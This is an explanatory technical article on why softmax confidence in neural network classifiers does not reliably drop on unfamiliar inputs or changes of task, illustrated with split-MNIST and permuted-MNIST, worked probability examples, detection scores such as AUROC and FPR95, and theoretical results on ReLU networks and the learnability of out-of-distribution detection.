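# Why softmax classifiers do not reliably notice a change of task or data, and what split-MNIST tests show

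## What a softmax classifier reports, and what counts as a change of task

A softmax classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input it produces one probability per class, and the probabilities sum to one. Many programs that classify images, text or sound work this way. Users normally take the class with the highest probability as the answer, and they can mistake that probability for a measure of how much to trust the answer.

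Softmax classifiers have trouble with inputs that belong to none of their classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier has no output for "face", so it will give the highest probability to some dish. Ideally that probability would be visibly low, so that a program checking the output could refuse the photo. Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and inputs from a different source, such as the selfie, out-of-distribution (OOD).

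The same hope applies to a network that learns several tasks in sequence. If its confidence dropped whenever it received a new kind of data, nobody would need to announce the change.

### From an image to a probability

The usual small example is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) uses a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each, followed by an output layer.

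An image of a 7 enters the network as 784 brightness values. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies those values by its own weights, adds them up, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer does the same to the first layer's 400 outputs, and its own 400 outputs are the image's features, also called its final-layer activations. The output layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each of the ten digits. These ten sums are the logits, which can be any real number.

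The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. Suppose our 7 gets a logit of 9 for "7", 4 for "1" and 0 for everything else. The exponentials are about 8,103, then 55, then 1 for each of the other eight digits. So "7" gets 99.2% of the total, "1" gets 0.7%, and the rest share 0.1%.

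The second image is a sloppy 1 with a long flag at the top. Its logits are 5 for "7", 4.8 for "1" and 0 for each of the other digits, which gives 53.4% for "7", 43.7% for "1" and 2.9% for the other eight together. The predicted class is "7" for both images, but for the second, "7" is less than ten percentage points ahead of "1".

There are two common ways to put a number on that hesitation, and Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, use "softmax confidence" for either. One is the largest probability: 0.992 for the clean 7 and 0.534 for the sloppy 1. The other is the entropy,

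$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum (2.30, for ten classes) when all classes are equal. Low entropy means high confidence. The clean 7 scores 0.05 and the sloppy 1 scores 0.86.

Largest probability and entropy can rank outputs differently. An output split evenly between two digits and an output with 50% on one digit and the rest spread evenly over the other nine have the same largest probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.79. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest probability, also tried a measure closely related to entropy, and found that the detection results were highly correlated. With two classes, the measures always rank inputs the same way, because the larger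 probability determines the smaller one.

All this describes a conventional network with one fixed set of weights and no extra component for detecting unusual inputs. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class.

### Two reasons to be unsure

The uncertain output is sensible for the sloppy 1. Some people's 1s look like other people's 7s, and no amount of training data would show which digit this writer meant. Uncertainty that arises because the input itself is ambiguous between classes is called aleatoric uncertainty.

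A picture of a shoe, by contrast, is unambiguous to a person. If the digit classifier should be unsure about it, that is because its training data contained nothing like a shoe, and the uncertainty would disappear if someone added a shoe class with enough examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model having too little data of this kind. Pearce and colleagues draw the same contrast between a digit that looks partway between a 1 and a 7 and an image of clothing.

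Noticing a change of task requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the softmax has only one output for both kinds of uncertainty. A 53% for "7" might come from the sloppy digit or from the shoe, and the ten probabilities don't show which. So even if a classifier's confidence did fall on unfamiliar inputs, low confidence could also come from bad handwriting.

### What can change

"The data has changed" covers several situations, and they differ in how much a single image could possibly reveal.

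In the mildest change, the classes stay the same but the images look different, for example because the digits are tilted or come from a worse scanner. This is usually called covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper on describing such shifts, defines it as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label alone, so a tilted 7 is still labelled 7. Whether a detector should flag the tilted 7 depends on what the detector is for. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make this point about graph data (networks of linked nodes) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*. They count an example of a known class from a new source as in-distribution if the aim is to catch new classes, and as OOD if the aim is to catch new sources.

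Another kind of change is semantic shift, in which new classes appear. If a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 is shown a 6, every answer it can give is wrong. Yang and colleagues describe this as the case that most work on OOD detection tries to catch. Under covariate shift, by contrast, people usually want the classifier to keep answering correctly.

A new task can also reuse the old output labels. Suppose a network with two outputs, "first" and "second", has learned to call a 0 "first" and a 1 "second". In the next task, it must call a 2 "first" and a 3 "second". *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) treats this as a change of inputs only, since the list of outputs stays the same. But the digits are new, and the old outputs have new meanings. A 2 now has a correct output, and a network not yet trained on the new task has an even chance of choosing it, possibly with high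 confidence.

Finally, the labels can change their meaning while the images stay the same. He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, built such a test by shuffling the class labels of MNIST for each new task, so that nobody could guess the task from the images. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) gives 1,200 fixed images new random labels for every task, a harsher version that it classifies as "concept shift". Softmax confidence cannot signal this kind of change, because a network with fixed weights computes the same output from the same image, so its confidence is identical before and after. The change can be detected only from the labels. A fair test of whether confidence reacts to a change of task therefore has to change the images.

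### Split-MNIST and permuted-MNIST

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduced split-MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks: 0 against 1, 2 against 3, 4 against 5, 6 against 7 and 8 against 9. A small network trains on each pair in turn, without access to the earlier ones. The paper used split-MNIST to study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new, and this is still the benchmark's main use. Van de Ven and colleagues varied the design by assigning the digits to pairs at random in each run.

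Permuted-MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels. Each task has its own random shuffle, which is the same for all its images. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) uses ten tasks, and each shuffle rearranges 1,024 pixels, including the images' blank border. The shuffled images look like static to a person. This is a severe case of covariate shift.

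Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argue that permuted-MNIST is an unrealistically easy test. An image under a new pixel shuffle resembles nothing from earlier tasks, so a model will be uncertain about it. They say real changes tend to bring inputs that are easily confused with old ones, which leads a model to make confident false predictions. Split-MNIST has this property, since a 7 can look like a 1. If they are right, a method that detects every new shuffle may still miss the change from one pair of digits to the next, and split-MNIST is the more informative test, even though it is a toy problem.

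### Whether anyone says which task it is

Results on either benchmark mean little unless we know what information the network is given at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three conditions, each of which sets a different problem using the same images.

| Condition | Split-MNIST | Permuted-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Task given | From the pair 0/1, which digit? | Under this known shuffle, which digit? |
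| Task not needed | First or second digit of its pair? | Under an unknown shuffle, which digit? |
| Task to be inferred | Which of the ten digits? | Which digit, and which shuffle? |

The literature calls these task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental learning. In domain-incremental learning, the network could identify the task before answering, but it does not have to, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that doing so is not necessarily the most effective approach. For a plain network trained on the five pairs in turn, van de Ven and colleagues measured about 84% accuracy when the task was given and 20% when the network had to infer it.

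The output layer usually differs between these conditions. When the task is given, each task can have its own output units, or "head". Zenke and colleagues used separate heads for split-MNIST to stop digits from different tasks from interfering with each other at the output. The alternative is a single head shared by all tasks, with two units if every pair of digits reuses the labels "first" and "second", or ten if each digit has its own unit.

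Heads affect confidence directly, because the softmax divides only by the units in use. The sloppy 1 from earlier has logits of 5 for "7", 4.8 for "1" and 0 elsewhere. With all ten units in use, the network answers "7" at 53%, which is wrong and has low confidence. If the task is known to be 0 against 1, the softmax compares only 4.8 with 0, and the network answers "1" at 99.2%, even though the image and its features haven't changed. Farquhar and Gal use the same confusion of 1 with 7 to explain why separate heads make a method look better than it is.

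Suppose instead that we are not told the task, so we try each head and keep the most confident answer. The 6/7 head has logits of 5 and 0 and gives "7" at 99.3%. This is a tenth of a percentage point higher than the 0/1 head's confidence, so we assign the image to the wrong task. (Separately trained heads would not share one set of logits like this, so the numbers are only an illustration.) Task inference means working out from an input alone which of several learned tasks it belongs to.

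Task-change detection is the separate problem of noticing that a stream of data has switched to a different task, whether or not the network has seen that task before. The standard benchmarks provide the task boundaries. Van de Ven and Tolias assume clear boundaries between tasks during training, so accuracy in any of the three conditions is no evidence about whether a network could have found the boundaries itself.

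### Scoring a detector

To use confidence as a detector, someone has to choose a threshold and treat every input below it as unfamiliar. Two scores dominate the literature, and ten images are enough to show how they work. Say a digit classifier gives these largest probabilities:

- five digits: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90, 0.60
- five shoes: 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that it can be read as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. The digit has higher confidence than the shoe in 21 of the 25 possible digit-shoe pairs, so the AUROC is 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

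FPR95 (FPR stands for false positive rate) is the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it this way, with in-distribution inputs as the "positives". With only five digits, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be 0.60. Three of the five shoes also pass, so the FPR95 is 60%, which is poor because lower is better. The same ten numbers look respectable on the score based on the 25 pairs, because a single low-confidence digit affects only a few pairs but lowers the threshold for FPR95.

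AUROC also depends only on order. If we squeezed all ten probabilities into the range between 0.990 and 0.999 without reordering them, it would stay at 84%, even though the classifier would appear nearly certain that every shoe was a digit. Something close to this happens in practice. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, the largest probability averaged 91%, but the AUROC was still 90%. Even with a good ranking, a threshold that accepts 95% of digits raises about 50 false alarms per thousand digits, which is a lot if only one shoe turns up in the same period.

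When a softmax classifier's task changes, we want to know whether its confidence falls and, if so, whether the drop is large enough, on a single image or across many, for someone to act on.

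## What the softmax discards and what training never asks for

An image's unfamiliarity can lower a classifier's confidence only if it affects the logits in a way that the softmax preserves. The softmax discards the logits' overall level, which looks like the most useful quantity for spotting unfamiliar images.

### The common level of the logits

Add the same number $c$ to every logit. Each exponential grows by a factor of $e^c$, and so does their total, so the factor cancels:

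$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

In a network with two outputs, an image with logits of 10 and 2 gets a probability of 0.9997 for the first class. An image with logits of −2 and −10 also gets 0.9997, because the gap between the logits is 8 in both cases. If we read a logit as evidence for a class, the first image produced far more evidence in total, and we might guess that the second image matches neither class, but the probabilities don't show this difference.

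The softmax itself discards only the common level of the logits, since the differences between them can be recovered from the logarithms of the probabilities. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the loss more broadly, as a loss of absolute magnitudes, but doubling every logit does change the output because it doubles the differences. The paper's example involves a further loss from keeping only the largest probability, so outputs of 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 and of 0.70, 0.14, 0.16 get the same score.

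Could we just read the level off the logits before the softmax? *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) does something like this. It takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials as a measure of how common an input is, up to a constant. Our two images would score about 10 and −2. (The energy score, a detector that needs no change to the network, uses the same sum.)

However, ordinary training doesn't fix the level. *ZeroPoint* (2026), a paper on models that choose among options by scoring them, shows that adding the same number to all of an input's scores leaves every prediction and gradient unchanged, even if that number differs between inputs. Another network could therefore give the first image scores of −2 and −10 and the second 10 and 2, with the same predictions and training loss. The level may still carry information in a particular trained network, but the loss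 doesn't guarantee it.

### Which class, given that it is one of them

A softmax classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given the image $x$. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')$$

Here $p(x \mid y)$ is how common the image is within a class, $p(y)$ is how common the class is, and $p(x)$ is how common the image is overall. Suppose 0s and 1s are equally frequent, and an image turns up eight times per million 0s and twice per million 1s. The probability that it is a 0 is 80%. The probability is also 80% for an image that turns up eight times per trillion 0s and twice per trillion 1s. The second image is a million times rarer, but dividing by $p(x)$ removes that difference.

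The sum in $p(x)$ runs only over the trained classes, so the output gives the probability of each class on the condition that one of them is present. This is the closed-set assumption, and it leaves no way to answer "none of these". Even a ten-way tie at 10% each means only that the digits are equally likely, given that the image is a digit. *ZeroPoint* makes the same point about options in general. Equally bad options get the same equal shares as equally good ones, and an option that is only slightly less bad than the rest can take most of the total.

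Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *GIM*, illustrate the assumption with a network trained on three clusters of points in a plane. The network assigned points from a new, fourth cluster to class 3 with high confidence. They argue that such networks learn to tell the classes apart without learning where each class ends.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that classifier-based detection is misconceived. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if it has features that separate cats from dogs. They say that detectors based on softmax confidence measure the network's uncertainty about which trained class fits, rather than whether any of them does.

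Li and colleagues show that estimating $p(x)$ instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, which $p(x)$ alone doesn't determine. In their example, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate model of the familiar data is a bell curve at 0, but it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is about 86%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it a terrible description of the familiar data but raises the AUROC to about 92%, because larger numbers now rank as more suspicious. The softmax output lacks $p(x)$, and a perfect detector would also need information about the unfamiliar data.

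### What cross-entropy rewards

Training could in principle make up for some of this by teaching the network to give small gaps to strange images. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for one image of class $c$ is

$$L = -\ln p_c = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its gradient with respect to each logit is simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network with outputs for "0" and "1" sees a 0 and produces logits of 2 and 0. It gives the correct class 88.1%. The gradient is −0.119 for the correct logit and +0.119 for the wrong one, and since training moves against the gradient, it pushes the correct logit up and the wrong one down by equal amounts. The two numbers always sum to zero, so there is never a push on the common level.

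With two classes, the loss depends only on the gap $g$ between the correct logit and the wrong one:

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-g})$$

| Gap | Probability of correct class | Loss | Size of push on each logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The push to widen the gap between the correct class's score and the others shrinks but never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, doubling all the weights and offsets in its output layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every image, so no finite set of weights is the best one. In practice, the weights stop growing because training ends or because the designer adds a penalty on large weights.

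Two papers propose methods meant to remove this pressure. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) multiplies the logits by a constant during training and drops the constant afterwards. With a constant of 10, a gap of 8 reached in training would shrink to 0.8, and the network's confidence would fall from 99.97% to 69%. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) holds the length of the logit vector fixed throughout training. For one unfamiliar image, the paper reports extreme confidence after ordinary training and nearly equal probabilities, around 0.1 each, after training with the fixed length. This is only one image, but the result suggests that training for larger gaps on the training images also affects unfamiliar images, because they pass through the same weights.

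The loss also has a gap in its coverage. It is an average over training images, so two networks that agree on every digit have the same loss, even if one is undecided about shoes and the other is certain that they are 1s. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write down the sort of term that is missing:

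$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{CE}}(y_i, x_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \ln p_k(Z)\right]$$

The left part is the usual cross-entropy. The right part penalises the network for high confidence on images $Z$ drawn from outside the task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing the penalty requires such images, so Hein and colleagues supplied smoothed noise, half of it made by shuffling the pixels of training images.

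Adding an output for "none of these" is easy, but the network also needs examples of what belongs there, and the result depends on which examples the designer picks. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the keyboard and porcupine classes.

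### A 7 shown to a network that knows 0 and 1

Split-MNIST makes the restriction as tight as it can be, because each task has only two classes. After the first task, the network's output for any image depends on a single number, the gap

$$g = z_1 - z_0 = (w_1 - w_0)\cdot h + (b_1 - b_0)$$

where $h$ is the list of 400 features, $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the weights that turn features into the two logits, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ are constant offsets. The features affect the output only through one weighted sum. Now show the network a 7. If the weighted sum responds to upright strokes and the 7 has one, $g$ might be 5, and the network answers "1" at 99.3%. A real 1 with a gap of 5 gets the same answer at the same confidence. The bar across the top of the 7 may well produce a combination of features that no 0 or 1 ever produced, but if it leaves the weighted sum unchanged, it has no effect on the output.

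Using the entropy instead of the largest probability doesn't help, since with two classes both rank images by the size of the gap between the two logits. Pearce and colleagues describe the consequence in terms of the decision boundary, the set of points where the two logits are equal. If the threshold accepts 95% of the training data, either measure flags an unfamiliar input only if its features lie closer to the boundary than those of the accepted 95%. A 7 whose features lie far from the boundary on the "1" side will pass, however unusual those features are.

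Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, does not help either. It turns $|g|$ into $|g|/T$ for every image. A large $T$ makes all the probabilities less extreme, but the images stay in the same order of confidence, so AUROC and FPR95 do not change.

With three or more classes, temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, one image might have logits of 2, 0, 0 and another 10, 9, 0. At $T = 1$ the first has the higher confidence, 79% against 73%. At $T = 10$ the second does, 44% against 38%, because a high temperature gives more weight to how far the third logit is below the highest. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) combines a temperature of 1,000 with a small change to each image's pixels, chosen to raise its confidence, and reports large improvements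 on most datasets. With two classes, temperature alone could not help, but the pixel change still could, since it alters the gap between the logits and familiar images tend to respond to it more strongly.

### Is the softmax to blame?

One can object that this criticises the softmax for failing at something it was not meant to do. Hein and colleagues themselves note that, in Bayesian decision theory, the softmax is the correct function to pair with cross-entropy, because it turns the network's outputs into estimates of $p(y \mid x)$. If every input really is a 0 or a 1, discarding the common level does no harm.

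The softmax output estimates $p(y \mid x)$, which doesn't measure how familiar an input is, so a program that uses it to judge familiarity is relying on a side effect. For an image that could never occur in the training distribution, $p(x)$ is zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The network then has no correct value of $p(y \mid x)$ to estimate, so an output of 99% is no more wrong than one of 50%.

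The objection also means that the softmax is only partly to blame. Hein and colleagues prove that a different kind of network, with the same softmax and loss, gives nearly equal probabilities away from the training examples because its logits fade to zero there. Confidence can therefore fall on unfamiliar inputs, but cross-entropy doesn't require the logits to fade this way. Whether they do depends on the rest of the network.

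### Whether detection can be learned at all

A separate question is whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues treated this as a problem in learning theory. Their learner trains only on familiar data and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data, which can be any mixture from a collection fixed in advance. Detection is learnable if, for every mixture in the collection, the learner's error approaches the lowest its type of detector can reach as the number of training examples grows.

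If the collection contains every possible mixture, overlap between digits and outsiders makes detection unlearnable. Suppose 10% of digits and 10% of outsiders look exactly alike, and all other inputs are easy to classify. A detector that accepts the look-alikes is wrong about 10% of outsiders, and one that rejects them is wrong about 10% of digits. If outsiders make up a tenth of the inputs, accepting gives an error rate of 1% and rejecting gives 9%. If they make up nine tenths, the two error rates swap. The learner must choose a rule without having seen any outsiders, so it can't know which rule gives the lower error.

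Ruling out overlap helps less than one might expect. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected networks, including those that threshold a softmax score, can learn detection without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and that a large enough network can then learn it. MNIST images meet this condition, since 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels allow about $10^{1888}$ images. In principle, an enormous network could memorise every digit image that will ever turn up and reject the rest.

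Fang and colleagues present this result as theoretical support for softmax-based detection, but the support is rather weak for our purposes. The theorem shows that some learning algorithm could find a network whose softmax score works as a detector, not that cross-entropy training on digits will produce one. The network that works as a detector may also be separate from the one that classifies.

The theoretical results are better for "far" outsiders, which are at least some fixed distance from all familiar data, than for "near" ones, which have similar content or style and are likely to overlap with it. Fang and colleagues leave the near case open and conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They count even MNIST against pictures of clothing as near, so a switch from one pair of handwritten digits to another is surely near too.

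Two later papers extend the analysis. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues show that similar impossibility results hold for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common outsiders are, because the best ranking against one kind of outsider need not be the best against another. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

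Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found the earlier results too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others. They disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper, which said roughly that detection is learnable whenever a class of rules simple enough for ordinary learning contains a perfect detector. Their counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. No matter how many familiar numbers the learner has seen, infinitely many others could still be the exception.

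They also relaxed the definition of success. The stricter definition requires knowing in advance how many examples will be enough, while the looser one requires only that the learner eventually succeeds.

| What we may assume | Looser version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs also lie in a region of known maximum size |
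| No overlap, and either kind of data has a density that varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, under the same extra condition |

"No" here means the assumption isn't enough by itself. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better than the worst-case theory predicts because real datasets have helpful properties like these.

For inputs separated by a known distance, their method draws a ball of that radius around every training example, accepts any input that falls inside a ball and rejects the rest. Pixel values are bounded, so images satisfy the size condition too, although covering all the ways to write a digit could take an impractical number of examples. The method works because it keeps the training examples and measures distances to them. A conventional network keeps only its weights, and the cross-entropy loss does not make its features preserve those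 distances.

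## Why confidence rises far from the training data

Cross-entropy training doesn't require confidence to fall on unfamiliar inputs. In the most common kind of network, confidence eventually rises as inputs get farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that the largest class probability approaches 100% in almost every direction.

### A network made of linear pieces

The theorem concerns networks whose hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), like those in the MNIST network described earlier.

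A tiny example has one input, $x$, and one hidden unit, which outputs $\max(0, x)$. Class A always gets a logit of 0. Class B gets twice the hidden unit's output, minus 1, so the gap between the logits is

$$g = 2\max(0, x) - 1$$

Suppose the training examples of A lie near $x = 0$ and those of B near $x = 1$. The network classifies both correctly, assigning 73% probability to A at $x = 0$ and 73% to B at $x = 1$. The gap is constant up to $x = 0$, where the hidden unit switches on, and then rises with a constant slope of 2.

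A larger network behaves the same way in more dimensions. For any given image, each hidden unit is either on or off. Until one of them switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its logits are

$$z = Vx + a$$

where $V$ has one row of weights for each class and $a$ is a list of offsets. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region, and crossing into another region changes $V$ and $a$. With 800 hidden units there are at most $2^{800}$ patterns, so the number of regions is enormous but finite. Hein and colleagues note that convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling all keep this structure, so the theorem covers many image classifiers as well as small digit networks.

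### Following an input outward

Take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The image moves along a ray that starts at the all-black image and passes through $x$. The theorem states that for almost any $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

provided that no region has two classes with identical rows in $V$.

The first step of the proof is to show that the ray ends up in a single region. Linear regions are convex, which means a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses finitely many borders and stays in the same region after the last one.

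In that final region, the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$. Each logit changes at a constant rate, $v_k \cdot x$, as $\alpha$ grows. Let $k$ be the class with the highest rate. Its probability is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k)\cdot x + a_l - a_k}}$$

Every exponent contains $\alpha$ times a negative number, so as $\alpha$ grows the sum shrinks towards zero and the probability tends to 1. The argument fails if there is a tie for the highest rate, but two different rows tie only for inputs on one particular plane, so the theorem holds for "almost any" $x$.

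In the small example, the gap for positive $x$ is $2x - 1$. Confidence is 73% at $x = 1$, where the training examples are, and 99.9% at $x = 4$, where there are none. At $x = 10$, it is about six parts in a billion below 100%.

Confidence can increase even when the winning logit falls. If the two logits were $-\alpha$ and $-3\alpha$, both would fall as the input moved outward, but the gap between them would grow by 2 for each unit of $\alpha$.

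The left side of the example shows what the condition on $V$ rules out. For negative $x$, both logits are constant, so confidence in A stays at 73% however negative $x$ becomes. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having this property in all its outer regions, and they leave open how to enforce it during training.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network got its weights. It applies to random weights and to weights trained with a penalty on overconfidence, so a better loss function can make the high confidence start farther from the training data but can't remove it.

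The result depends on the ReLU, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exactness at Inference* that it doesn't automatically extend to smooth alternatives. But when they measured a network that used one of these, the GELU, its output diverged on both sides. We might have expected the output to level off on one side, because the GELU is nearly linear for large positive inputs but approaches zero for large negative ones.

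### Why adjusting the output doesn't help

Temperature scaling divides the gap by a constant, so the gap still grows without limit. In the example, a temperature of 10 cuts the confidence at $x = 4$ from 99.9% to 67%, but confidence returns to 99.9% by $x = 35.5$.

A minimum confidence threshold doesn't help, because it would reject real examples of B before it rejected anything farther out. Rejecting very high confidence isn't an easy fix either, since a good digit classifier is also nearly certain about most ordinary digits. Hein and colleagues add that combining temperature scaling with a small change to the pixels won't catch these inputs, because the change moves the image in the direction of increasing confidence.

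### Networks whose logits fade

The network mentioned earlier whose logits fade to zero away from the training examples is a radial basis function (RBF) network. It computes its logits from distances:

$$z_k = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training examples, $w_{kl}$ is the weight that example $l$ has for class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades.

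Hein and colleagues worked out how far from the examples an input must be for the probabilities to be nearly equal. With $K$ classes, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{W}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $W$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $W = 10$, confidence is within one percentage point of 50% for any input more than 2.5 units from every training example. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks "a very important open problem".

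### How quickly it happens in trained networks

The theorem gives no distance at which confidence becomes high, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They made images of random noise, multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor, and recorded the smallest factor at which a trained network reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks), and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

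The tests also used ordinary images from other collections. The MNIST network had a mean confidence of 99.1% on test digits, 82.1% on handwritten letters (AUROC 88.3%), 65.4% on pictures of clothing (AUROC 97.2%) and 49.2% on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 99.6%).

Photographs look less like digits than letters do, but they got lower confidence. We would expect the opposite if these images were far out on the theorem's rays. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar drift towards cautious predictions on several image and text datasets. This suggests that the growth of confidence along the rays is the smaller cause of overconfidence on image benchmarks.

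Hein and colleagues then tried two versions of their penalty for high confidence on noise. The simpler version fills half of each training batch with smoothed noise images. The stronger version changes each pixel of such an image by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, searching for the changes that raise confidence the most, and applies the penalty to the resulting image instead. The table gives mean confidence on the unfamiliar images, with AUROC in brackets.

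| Trained on | Shown | Ordinary training | Noise penalty | Worst-case noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 65.4% (97.2%) | 37.3% (99.4%) | 23.9% (99.8%) |
| MNIST | Letters | 82.1% (88.3%) | 78.7% (89.5%) | 75.2% (91.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% (85.0%) | 32.7% (97.8%) | 26.3% (98.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% (85.6%) | 76.1% (85.0%) | 76.4% (85.2%) |

The penalty helped a lot with clothing and house numbers, a little with letters, and not at all with CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but different classes. Even with the stronger version, a threshold that accepted 95% of digits also accepted 31% of letters, down from 37%. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the images have a similar structure. A new pair of digits resembles the old digits at least as closely as letters do, so I expect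 noise training to do little for split-MNIST.

The search did matter for images close to the noise. After the simpler version, the CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 10% on noise, but the researchers could still find images near the noise on which its mean confidence was 98.5%. After the stronger version, its mean confidence on the images they found this way was only 11.2%.

The stronger penalty delayed the rise in confidence far from the data but didn't prevent it. The median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

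### Can an image be far away?

The main objection to applying the theorem to images is that pixel values have a maximum. A typical MNIST digit already has some nearly white pixels, so it can barely be scaled up before it stops being a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

The objection seems decisive for split-MNIST. A 7 shown to a network trained only on 0s and 1s has the same range of pixel values as the training digits and no more ink than a typical 0. It isn't a brighter version of a training image, so the theorem gives us no reason to expect either high or low confidence on it.

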